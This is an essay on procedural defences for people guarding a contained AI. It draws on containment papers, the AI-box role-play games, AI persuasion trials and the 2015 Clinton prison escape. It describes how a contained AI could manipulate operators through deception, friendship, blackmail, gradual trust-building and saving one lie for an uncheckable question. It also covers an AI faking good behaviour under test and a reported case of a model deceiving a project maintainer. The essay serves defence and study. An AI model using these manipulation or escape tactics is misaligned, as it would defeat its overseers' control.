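# Procedural defences for people who interact with a contained AI

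## The operator as the way out of an isolated system

A contained AI has no network connection and no machinery of its own, so it can affect the world only through what it tells people. Containment is also called boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the three words interchangeably. An operator is anyone who asks such a system questions, reads its answers or can change its confinement. Procedural defences are working rules that protect operators from manipulation, which is influence that works by misleading a person or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving sound reasons.

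The main candidates are five procedural defences. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for a critical act or to approve it, and each must be able to recognise a wrong one. Operator rotation sets a schedule for replacing the people in contact with the AI, so that no relationship lasts long. A session limit caps the length of each conversation. A screening model is a weaker but trusted AI that reads the contained AI's messages and warns the operator, or blocks or rewrites the messages. A personnel reliability programme, like those run by custodians of nuclear weapons, vets people before they take up a dangerous duty, monitors them while they hold it and removes them if they show signs of unreliability.

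### Why anyone would build one

Developers usually contain an AI to test it. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental work, to appear in a laboratory as an experiment with bugs in it. Its developers would have to test it to learn its aims and abilities, and the tests might be dangerous. The paper's example is a program that learns to get high scores at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run arbitrary code on the console. A capable enough program might exploit the same bugs for a better score, find another hole in the software around the game, and run code on the laboratory's server, even though nobody gave it a harmful goal.

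A container lets such tests go ahead. Babcock and his co-authors did not expect it to hold forever. In 2017 they described it as a tool for developing AIs with sturdier safety properties, such as corrigibility, a disposition to help people find and fix the system's faults, or at least not to resist their efforts.

Others want to use the AI as well as study it. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a confinement protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while humanity benefits from it. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) considered "oracles", confined AIs that only answer questions. He judged them strictly safer than AIs in general but still not particularly safe, because people remain vulnerable to traps, social engineering (tricking a person instead of breaking into a machine) and dependence on the answers.

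In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) tried to combine all the known ideas for confining an AI into one design, but conceded that a very effectively isolated system would be rather useless, good only for some abstract mathematics. So at least one channel stays open, and somebody has to read the output.

### What isolation leaves open

An air gap, which disconnects an AI's computer from the internet, doesn't stop the AI from tampering with its own test results. Developers who find the gap inconvenient may make connections to get round a technical problem, as Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016. More unusual routes include messages hidden in images or in the pattern of a computer's power use, but these also need somebody to receive them.

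The act that releases the AI may look trivial, such as someone plugging in a cable without knowing what it is for. According to a survey of the field, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a confined AI could study its guards' background, training, beliefs and state of mind, then influence them through deception, friendship, blackmail or bribery. Very little of that requires technical skill, so better sandboxing software would not solve the problem.

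Babcock and colleagues included a short section on the human side of containment in 2017. Some of the problems they describe are common to any high-security site: the stakes are high, people under stress make mistakes, an employee might release the AI on purpose for ideological reasons, and a working prototype would attract spies. They saw an advantage in the fact that only a handful of people need to deal directly with a contained AI, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Most research on human error in security instead concerns laypeople, or staff scattered through a large company. The unusual problem is the AI itself, because the few people who deal with it "could be exposed to extremely clever trickery". The evidence they gave was informal and came from role-playing games in which a person playing the AI tried to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. They added that nobody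 had yet explored countermeasures, or looked at how an AI might get people to open the container by accident.

The same guidelines earlier report encouraging progress on human factors, but that progress consists of Yampolskiy's proposals for narrowing the communication channel until even a superintelligence could not trick anyone through it. These proposals protect operators by barely letting the AI speak, so they do not help an operator who has to hold a real conversation with it.

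Training, at least, has some evidence behind it from ordinary office life, though the results are discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised experiment at a large healthcare organisation, in which more than 19,500 employees were sent ten simulated phishing campaigns (fraudulent emails with a link to click). UC San Diego's account of the work, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, says the training built into the exercise reduced the likelihood of clicking by only 2%. These employees were not selected for their resistance to trickery, and a laboratory could train a dozen people far more intensively than a hospital trains thousands. Still, the evidence gives little support to a plan that relies on training alone.

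### Three grades of containment

The protection a laboratory gets depends on how much burden it will accept. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures into three grades by the burden they place on the developer, and the 2017 guidelines supplied most of the examples.

| Grade | Cost to the researcher | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, comparable to adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
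| Medium | Noticeable loss of performance or ease of development, within the same order of magnitude | Stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; redundant outside supervision in real time, tested by drills; specialised hardware |
| Heavy | Severe loss of performance, ease of development or usefulness | A few yes/no answers, shuffled before output; running the AI on encrypted data throughout; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

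The authors thought that researchers who believe they are far from human-level AI will accept only light containment, and that in a race, heavy containment would make anyone who adopted it fall behind. That leaves medium containment as the most that a responsible but hurried laboratory is likely to adopt.

By this measure, the five procedures mostly count as medium. They require paid staff, slow the work and make the AI somewhat less useful, and they leave it able to talk. Two of the medium examples in the table are similar to these procedures. Outside supervision resembles having a second person in the room, and wiping what the AI has learned about its researchers is a partial reset (a reset returns the AI to an earlier state, so that it keeps no memory of past conversations). The procedures also suit only AIs within a certain range of ability. Babcock and his co-authors held that past some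 level of intelligence, nobody should have two-way conversations with an untrusted AGI. Turchin put the useful and still containable level at roughly that of ten people working together, a number he called an intuitive bet.

### Exposure, and which procedure reduces it

Exposure is how much opportunity an AI has to manipulate its operator. It depends on how long the two are in contact, how freely the AI can express itself, how much it knows about the operator, and what the operator can do alone.

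Session limits and rotation both reduce contact time, but on different scales. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) distinguishes acute persuasion, which takes a few interactions over minutes or days, from gradual persuasion, which takes weeks or months. In the paper's scenarios, gradual persuasion often builds trust that acute persuasion later exploits. A session limit shortens each acute attempt. On its own, it does little about a hundred short, pleasant, accurate conversations with the same person, which rotation is meant to prevent.

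Screening an AI's messages, by filtering them or paraphrasing them in neutral language, restricts what it can say and in what tone. This gives it fewer ways to influence the operator.

Rotating operators makes what the AI has learned about any one of them useless, and resetting the AI deletes that knowledge. In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues counted personal details of the researchers as sensitive information, along with books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship. They thought researchers could hide this material because they control everything a contained AI learns from. That reasoning holds up less well now that developers train language models on enormous collections of public text, including sales manuals, so the models already contain general knowledge of how to influence people. A laboratory can still hide details about the operator, such as who she is, what she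 worries about and which arguments have persuaded her.

A two-person rule limits what one operator can do alone. The AI can try to manipulate operators as freely as before, but it gains less from winning one over, because that person can no longer let it out alone.

Vetting falls outside this scheme because it doesn't reduce the operator's exposure. A well-chosen operator may be harder to bribe or blackmail, but he spends just as many hours with the AI.

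Turchin's list of protections against social manipulation already included much of this. He proposed that no single person have the authority to release the AI, that operators' personal data be kept secret, that every operator have a supervisor, and that there be time delays before anyone acts. He argued for these measures by analogy with airline cockpits, where a second pilot catches the first one's mistakes, and reported no tests of them on an AI.

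### The patient adversary

A safeguard that works for an afternoon may fail over a year against a patient adversary, an opponent that can wait, behave well for long periods, spread an attempt over many contacts and try again after failure. The nearest official term is *advanced persistent threat*, which the US standards agency NIST defines as a skilled and well-resourced attacker that pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period and adapts to the defenders' efforts. NIST's definition is meant for human hackers, and good behaviour matters more when the adversary is an AI. Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an AGI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is looking for. Months of good behaviour from such an AI are therefore weak evidence that it has that property.

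The arithmetic of repetition is simple. Let p be the chance that one attempt at manipulation succeeds. The attempt fails with chance 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an operator resists 999 out of 1,000 attempts (p = 0.001), the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If every message can carry an attempt, an operator who reads fifty messages a day could face 1,000 attempts in twenty working days.

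When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and n. A procedure that makes each attempt ten times less likely to work reduces the 63% to about 10%, but an adversary can raise it back to 63% by making ten times as many attempts. Turchin did the same calculation for the defender. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a laboratory could ask 1,000 questions and have a 90% chance of avoiding one. He advised asking few questions.

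The phishing trial shows something like this happening to real people. UC San Diego reports that 10% of employees clicked on a link in the first month, and that more than half had clicked at least once by the eighth month. Ten independent tries at 10% each would give a 65% chance of at least one click. The match is loose because the lures differed from one another, but a modest failure rate still led most employees to click at least once in under a year, against an attacker that wasn't adapting.

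The formula assumes that p stays the same and that no attempt affects the next. Both assumptions can fail, which can make success more or less likely than the formula predicts. An AI that remembers what went wrong last time will raise p, which is one more argument for resets. Detection lowers the chance that the AI ever succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance 0.001 and gets the AI shut down for good with chance 0.01. The chance that it ever succeeds is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), about 9%, however long it keeps trying. This protection depends on someone recognising failed attempts, because the adversary risks nothing with an attempt that looks like an ordinary answer.

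Operators also differ in how easily they give in. If one operator in a thousand would give in to any attempt and the other 999 to none, the average p is still 0.001. But a thousand attempts on one randomly chosen operator have only a 0.1% chance of producing at least one success, while one attempt on each of a thousand randomly chosen operators has a 63% chance. Under those conditions, rotation increases the danger because it keeps exposing new people to the AI.

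Defenders also rely on safeguards failing independently. Turchin calculates that about thirty safeguards, each with a 90% chance of failing, would all fail together only 4% of the time. That figure holds if there is no common-cause failure, the engineering term for one cause defeating several safeguards at once. An operator who has come to trust the AI might switch off the screening, exceed the time limit and vouch for the AI to a colleague, all in one evening.

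### How little direct evidence there is

Nobody knows what p might be for a contained AI and a trained operator. Levy and colleagues write that researchers have acknowledged the threat of AI persuasion to human control but have "not yet systematically studied" it. Their own trials so far used language models as persuaders and another model as judge, and experiments on people are still to come. They also surveyed eight researchers, who guessed on average that a scheming AI's persuasion would raise the chance of a control-undermining decision by some 20 to 30 percentage points. The guesses varied widely within each scenario, and a survey of eight people's opinions does not measure the actual effect.

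The incident that prompted part of the paper involved an AI with a network connection. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used false accounts to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and human vigilance stopped the attempt. This shows that a current model will try to deceive a stranger to complete a task, but it is little evidence of what would happen over a year of daily conversation with the same guard.

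The best records of the five procedures therefore come from prisons, nuclear weapons sites and other places where people guard something other than an AI, and from hospitals, laboratory experiments and ordinary chatbots on the open internet. These records are a fairly good guide to the human weaknesses that matter when people deal with a contained AI, but a less good guide to the opponent they face. A prisoner needs sleep and can read only a limited number of books about his guards, and a hospital medication check usually involves no opponent.

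## One undefended gatekeeper: the AI-box games and measured persuasion

To judge what a procedure adds, it helps to know how one person fares without it. The evidence comes from the AI-box games and from controlled trials. In the games, one player pretends to be a contained AI and tries to talk another player, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. This is roughly the right decision to study, but a human plays the AI. In the trials, researchers measure how far real language models can move people's answers, opinions and donations, which are much easier to change than a gatekeeper's decision.

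### The game

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, told a mailing list about two games he had played that year. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, an early AI-safety organisation. People kept telling him that a sealed AI would be harmless because its operators could always refuse to let it out. He replied that a much smarter AI would make them want to let it out, and he offered to play the AI himself to settle the matter.

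The players meet in a private text chat and talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after those two games. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time, although he says he kept to the AI player's rules in both games.

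The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything inside the story, but can't offer real money or arrange real threats. A release counts only if it is knowing and voluntary. The AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by persuading him to accept a blueprint or a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up.

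The players may reveal only the result unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy so that nobody could read a transcript, decide that the winning argument wouldn't have worked on them, and go on believing that a box would contain an AI.

### What the gatekeeper may not do

Most of the rules for the gatekeeper forbid a defence that a laboratory could require. A single gatekeeper can release the AI on his own authority. He may not talk to friends during the game or make the AI argue with an imaginary committee, so there is no two-person rule. He can't end the conversation early, and the AI player may continue past the two hours for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking, so there is no session limit. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed and resume the conversation, so there is no real delay. Nobody relieves him halfway through,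 and nobody filters or rewrites what he reads. He can't check the AI's claims independently, because the AI player makes up the results of any test he runs.

Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing a superhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine how it might persuade them. He did not select them for their resistance to manipulation.

Yudkowsky left out the procedures on purpose, because the claim in dispute was that one determined person can say no. The same rules page lists variants that would put some of them back. In one, the AI must convince all or a majority of a committee of gatekeepers. In another, each member can release the AI alone but is allowed to do so only together with the others. The AI can talk to any member in secret, and that member may then report the conversation to the rest, truthfully or falsely. That would have been a fair test of a two-person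 rule, but Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't have time for it and that anyone interested would have to do it without him.

### Who won

Yudkowsky won the first two games. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more, which he played after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. These challengers seemed to him more curious than sincerely convinced that they were immune, but the money tempted him, and he made sure they could afford to lose it. He won the first of the three and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. All he has said about his method is that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

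In total, gatekeepers released the AI in three of five games. Even if the five gatekeepers were a random sample of some population, the 95% confidence interval for the true release rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, many more than Yudkowsky, and won release in many of those games, but not all, according to LessWrong, a forum whose members have arranged many such games. His games had no time limit. He also approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him, so the AI's wins don't depend entirely on the sort of person who volunteers for a challenge.

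Later players described their games in more detail. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported two wins in 2013 after an earlier loss. In one he was the gatekeeper and set out to persuade the AI player to stay in the box. In the other he was the AI, and a gatekeeper called SoundLogic released him. Tuxedage had tightened the rules so that the gatekeeper could no longer type "k" after every message or browse the web during the game, because distraction broke the immersion he relied on. An operator who answers email between messages may therefore be safer than one who gives the AI his full attention. When a reader later asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision, he said that after a fair bit of thought he didn't, and described what had happened to him as a sort of phase that had lasted quite a while. If that is typical, a compulsory delay between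 deciding to release an AI and releasing it, which the game doesn't allow, would protect people.

Tuxedage then lost twice as the AI, to gatekeepers who each paid $300 to play and would have paid a total of $750 if he had won. Alexei, the first, had put his chance of losing at 2%. He also had the rules changed so that the gatekeeper, not the AI, decided the facts of the imaginary world. He held out for two and a half hours, but said he had come close to losing a couple of times, and came to believe he would have lost under the original rules. Alexei had to leave as soon as the time was up, and Tuxedage suspected that he would have got out if the session had been longer.

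The other gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, had given Tuxedage less than a 1% chance of winning. He had studied Tuxedage's published advice, guessed that Tuxedage worked from scripts, and misled him for half of a five-hour game. Even so, he thought there was a large chance he would have given in without that preparation. Knowing his opponent's methods evidently helped him, though a laboratory would rarely have the guarded AI's own account of its methods. Tuxedage's record later reached three wins and three losses.

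In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer who posts as Datawitch describes releasing Ra, a housemate playing the AI, after about four hours. No money was at stake. Datawitch had been certain of winning and took a while to realise that Ra was serious about being able to get out.

AI players also report failures. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describes an AI player who devised a new strategy for the game and still lost. In 2013, Tuxedage considered AI wins very much the exception among the many games people had played. Nobody keeps a full count, and dull games probably go unreported. One reader of Datawitch's account had won as gatekeeper without writing it up and wondered how many others had done the same.

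### What the games can show

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the games are too few and too oddly selected to show how often gatekeepers would release an AI. They do refute the belief that a confident gatekeeper is a safe one. Some gatekeepers who could imagine no argument that would move them, and who put their chance of losing near zero, lost or came close. Alexei drew that lesson from his own game, which he won. Confidence would therefore be a poor test for a laboratory to use when choosing operators.

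The obvious objection is that the gatekeepers knew no dangerous AI would get loose. They risked $10 or some embarrassment, and a few may have been happy to lose if it made other people take AI more seriously. The results partly support this objection. Yudkowsky won both games with trivial stakes and one of three with large stakes, and both gatekeepers who stood to lose $750 to Tuxedage refused to release the AI. Five high-stakes games are too few to settle the point, particularly as people who stake thousands of dollars may be stubborn to begin with. Commenting on Datawitch's report, two readers offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get them to release the AI, and one of them predicted that nobody would accept.

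Secrecy makes matters worse because, without a transcript, an outsider can't tell a gatekeeper who was persuaded to release the AI from one who was persuaded, or paid, to say so. Tuxedage partly addressed this by having other people read some of his logs and confirm that the players had followed the rules. Openness can also lead readers to doubt a result. When pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, let readers see what one gatekeeper had done, the top-rated comment was that a person worried about an unfriendly AI would never have done it. Yudkowsky had predicted that reaction, though the commenter may have been right.

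In other respects the game is harder for the AI than real containment would be. The AI player is an ordinary person who types at ordinary speed, usually has one evening, and must persuade the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. A real AI could use a trick instead, and would have much more time. Datawitch, exhausted after four hours, asked readers to imagine doing the same thing in an eight-hour shift every day. One reader replied that prisoners already play this game against their guards a million times a day and nearly always lose. Another listed several escapes in response, though none clearly involved persuading a guard.

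It is unclear how a gatekeeper's relationship with the AI player affects the outcome. Tuxedage advises against playing friends, because a friend can tailor arguments to the gatekeeper and the gatekeeper feels more sympathy. Ra lived with the gatekeeper, Datawitch, and knew them well. But Tuxedage also knew Alexei, misjudged his personality, and concluded that knowing each other had handicapped them both.

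### A quiz with a paid liar

A person played the AI in all these games, so the games can't show how a language model affects people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,242 people recruited online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either one of the other 354 participants or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

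When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans.

The 45.7% figure overstates the effect of the lies, because people also get quiz questions wrong on their own. People who worked alone answered 70.2% correctly. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1%, a drop of about 15 percentage points. Humans arguing for the wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 8 points. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, the AI again beat the human persuaders at deception, though not at persuasion overall.

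Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost about one point with each quiz question, while the humans stayed level. The decline came mainly from its lies. Compliance with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, but compliance with its right answers did not fall significantly. Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and so had probably seen through it. Their compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% afterwards, but compliance did not change significantly when quiz takers saw through a human liar.

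So people do learn within ten questions, but only if the AI lies often enough for someone to notice. In this trial, Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, on questions that people could partly judge for themselves. Its truthful answers did not measurably reduce their trust in it. A patient adversary could answer truthfully for months and save its one lie for a question that the operator couldn't check.

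### Against champions and canvassers

The quiz's human persuaders may not have been very good, but a larger set of trials from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute compared AI with human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

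The best human persuaders in each group won prizes of up to £1,000, except for the random laypeople, who competed for £10. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement beyond the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 |
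| Laypeople selected by tournament (87) | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | Choice of issues, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43) | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI at human length and speed | Prompt to persuade with information | About 10 |
| AI without limits (six models) | The same prompt | About 13 |

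The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, reread their own conversations with the results attached, and see what the AI would have said in their place. It didn't significantly improve their scores. Across all the human groups in the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's lead to how much it wrote. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write some 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 almost at once. When the experimenters held it to roughly 50 words every 90 seconds, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the number of claims closely tracked persuasiveness. Whether the claims were true mattered less, and participants were barely more likely to suspect their partner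 of making things up when a larger share of the claims was false.

This may be the study's most useful result for a laboratory. Limits on length and speed are an easy way to reduce exposure, but they removed only about 30% of the AI's effect. Even with those limits, the AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

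These effects faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months. This is mildly reassuring about a single conversation, but an operator would talk to the AI again the next day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

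### From a quiz answer to a broken rule

None of these numbers measures the chance that a contained AI would persuade its operator to release it. A quiz taker has to choose one of two answers, has no rule against changing his mind, and may sensibly listen to a partner who is right half the time. A custodian has a standing instruction that is meant to hold whatever anybody says, so he doesn't have to win the argument or even follow it. If he breaks the rule, he could lose his job and, if the fears about the AI are correct, a great deal more. By contrast, giving away part of a £1 bonus costs pennies, and many people already approve of giving to Save the Children.

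The custodian has also been warned that the AI may be hostile. Participants in the Oxford trials didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and nobody had told them their partner might be hostile. Knowing only that the words came from an AI might not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. A briefing on the AI's possible motives is a stronger warning than a label, but neither trial tested one.

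Another difference is that the shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is an average, which could come from nearly everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot. Release is a yes-or-no act, and one custodian is enough, so what matters is how many people would release the AI, which an average doesn't measure. One finding from the Oxford trials comes a little closer. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. Initial disagreement was clearly weak protection, but those participants were defending only an opinion, not a duty.

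These differences all suggest that a trained custodian would be harder to persuade than the people in the trials. But other features of the trials made persuasion harder for the AI than it would be in a laboratory. The AI had about 15 minutes with each stranger, followed a fixed strategy of supplying information, and could not draw on months of earlier helpful work.

A contained AI can also begin by asking for something smaller than its freedom. An operator makes many small decisions, such as whether to continue a session for another ten minutes, run a suggested script or mention a colleague's name. The stakes of each seem about as low as those of changing a quiz answer, so the trials are a better guide to these decisions than to the release itself. Small concessions can add up to a large one, as they did when two employees' favours to inmates helped with the 2015 escape from the Clinton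 prison in New York.

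## A patient adversary in custody: the 2015 Clinton prison escape

On 6 June 2015 two murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in Dannemora, New York, through a manhole outside its walls. They had cut through the steel at the back of their cells, crawled along a catwalk, broken through a brick wall and cut their way into and out of a steam pipe. Three weeks later, searchers shot Matt dead and captured Sweat. Two prison employees had helped them: Joyce Mitchell, a civilian supervisor in the tailor shop, and Gene Palmer, a corrections officer on their block.

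On the first anniversary of the escape, New York State's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a report of about 150 pages. Her office interviewed more than 175 people, including Sweat and Mitchell, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*. Both had reasons to slant their accounts. Some prison staff refused to cooperate even with immunity from prosecution, as WAMC reported in *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016), so investigators probably learned more about what the prisoners did than about what the staff knew.

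### The tailor-shop supervisor

Sweat approached Mitchell first. The Inspector General's report, as quoted in Gawker's *Some Highlights From the Insane New Report*, describes Matt telling Mitchell of his romantic feelings for her, as Sweat had done earlier. News reports from the week after the escape also put Sweat first, but *Professional Boundaries in Corrections* (Cooke, Hall and colleagues, 2019) puts Matt first.

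Matt's part began about nine months before the escape. Mitchell testified that he became flirtatious and made her feel special. The Inspector General thought his increasing requests for favours were more significant, because her answers showed that she would break prison rules for him. Matt benefited from each favour and also learned from it how much he could ask for next time.

Matt kissed Mitchell while they were alone in an adjoining workshop, fetching a machine part. She said she was frightened, and agreed when an investigator asked whether she had been excited too. She told nobody. When the investigator later asked why Matt might have believed they had a relationship, she answered, "Maybe because I didn't go to anybody and say anything." She admitted to one more sexual encounter in that workshop, but another prisoner testified that there were six to eight.

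Her silence after the kiss made it harder to report anything later. On the first day she could have complained that a prisoner had grabbed her, but a few weeks later she would also have had to explain why she had waited and what she had done for him in the meantime. By the end she was smuggling in hacksaw blades and other tools, and had agreed to meet the men outside and drive them away. She testified, as quoted by Cooke and colleagues, that they had "zoned in on my unhappiness" until she was caught up in a fantasy of a different life. Sweat said he had written her love notes only to placate her. A court sentenced Mitchell to up to seven years in prison.

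### The officer on the block

Palmer had much longer to get to know the two men. The Associated Press reported in *Prison guard* (2015) that he had worked at Clinton for more than 27 years and had known both prisoners for at least five. He had spent the previous eight years on the Honor Block, a unit where prisoners could cook their own meals and Matt and Sweat had neighbouring cells.

Palmer said in a signed statement that Matt gave him elaborate paintings and told him about other prisoners' illegal activities. In return, he said, he supplied paint and brushes, moved prisoners around and, four times over eight months, gave Sweat needle-nose pliers and a screwdriver. He also let Sweat onto the catwalk behind the cells, which the men later used in their escape, to rewire electrical boxes so that they could cook more easily on their hot plates.

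The favours all had innocent explanations, some of which the district attorney accepted. He told ABC News that the pliers were for the paintings and that he did not connect them with the escape (*Corrections Officer Gene Palmer Gave Prison Escapees Paint and Tools*).

One of Palmer's favours involved hiding evidence from his colleagues. When officials were investigating Sweat, Palmer had Matt bring two tubes of paint out of his cell and hid them on top of an air vent, according to court papers described in the Times-Enterprise's *Guard says he did favors for inmates* (2015). Palmer had bought the paint himself. He could now hardly report Matt for anything serious without risking that Matt would mention the paint.

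A week before the escape, Mitchell left a package of frozen ground beef in the tailor-shop freezer. She told investigators that she had hidden blades and tools in the meat. Palmer delivered the package to Matt in his cell. The district attorney had no proof that Palmer knew what was inside, and believed that he did not, partly because of a polygraph test. After the escape, Palmer burned some of the paintings and buried others.

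Palmer's help would not have counted as a win for the prisoners in Yudkowsky's AI-box game, because he gave it unknowingly. Matt and Sweat only needed him to believe that a friendly prisoner wanted dinner, not that they should go free.

### Rules on paper

The prison had rules against much of this. WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016) and WRVO's *Report calls security lapses at Dannemora prison 'inexcusable'* (2016) covered the failures at the gate, and the Inspector General's report documented the rest.

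| Procedure | What staff were supposed to do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Gate searches | Search employees' belongings routinely | Let Mitchell bring in tools unsearched (WAMC); did not use metal detectors regularly (WRVO) |
| Night rounds | See "skin and breathing or other movement" for every prisoner | Skipped many, if not most, rounds on the Honor Block or did them carelessly (Gawker) |
| Cell searches | Find damage and contraband | On 21 March 2015, missed a hole 18½ by 14½ inches in Matt's cell, which measured about 48 square feet (WAMC) |
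| Supervision | Security staff oversee civilian employees | Let Mitchell openly ignore her supervisors (WAMC) |
| Training | Teach staff how prisoners manipulate them | Showed officers a 25-minute video within a 320-hour course; gave civilians a session within 40 hours (Cooke and colleagues) |

The Associated Press's *Investigation finds major security lapses in prison breakout* reports that the Inspector General called the lapses longstanding. The night rounds show most clearly how completely a routine had collapsed. Sweat spent 85 nights out of his cell exploring the tunnels under the prison, according to the Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* (2016). Officers should have carried out more than 400 checks while he was away, and one proper check would have ended the plan.

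If each check independently had a 1% chance of being done properly, the chance that all 400 would fail was 0.99^400, or about 2%. So either the true rate was lower or the failures were not independent. The second is very likely, because officers on the same block shared the same habits. With a common-cause failure like this, twice as many rounds might have caught nothing more.

Sweat left a crude decoy in his bed, made of stuffed trousers and a hooded sweatshirt, with nothing that looked like skin. Officers following the rule about seeing flesh and breathing would have discovered it, but that check takes longer than glancing at a shape under a blanket, and on almost every night of an officer's career both give the same result. One officer on duty on the night of the escape testified, "We get lazy", and described doing crosswords and reading, but insisted that he and his colleague were still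 paying attention to the block.

The prisoners knew about this lapse because they had sometimes stayed up painting into the early hours and noticed that a couple of the officers weren't walking their rounds. The officers' supervisors had paperwork, some of it false, recording that the rounds had taken place.

### Who noticed

Officials questioned Mitchell within the year before the escape about an alleged relationship with Sweat but concluded that they had too little evidence to act, according to two anonymous sources cited in *Female New York Prison Employee Was Investigated* (Margolin and Katersky, 2015). The district attorney confirmed on the record that there had been a complaint and that it did not provide "sufficient information" to remove her, TIME reported. TIME's sources said that Matt won her affection after that investigation.

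If that order is right, the inquiry left a vulnerable employee in place and ended official scrutiny of the doubt about her. The officials may have applied a fair standard of evidence for dismissing someone, but they needed less evidence to move her to a job away from prisoners or to search her bag. Reports of over-familiarity usually begin as weak evidence, because the people involved have good reason to hide it.

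Other prisoners knew more than the officials did. One testified that Matt had asked him to stand lookout. Prisoners who speak up may suffer for it. Cooke and colleagues describe a federal jail case in which inmates tried to report an officer's relationship with a man convicted of murdering two detectives. Other officers who had been involved with her blocked the reports, and the inmates who made them faced retaliation.

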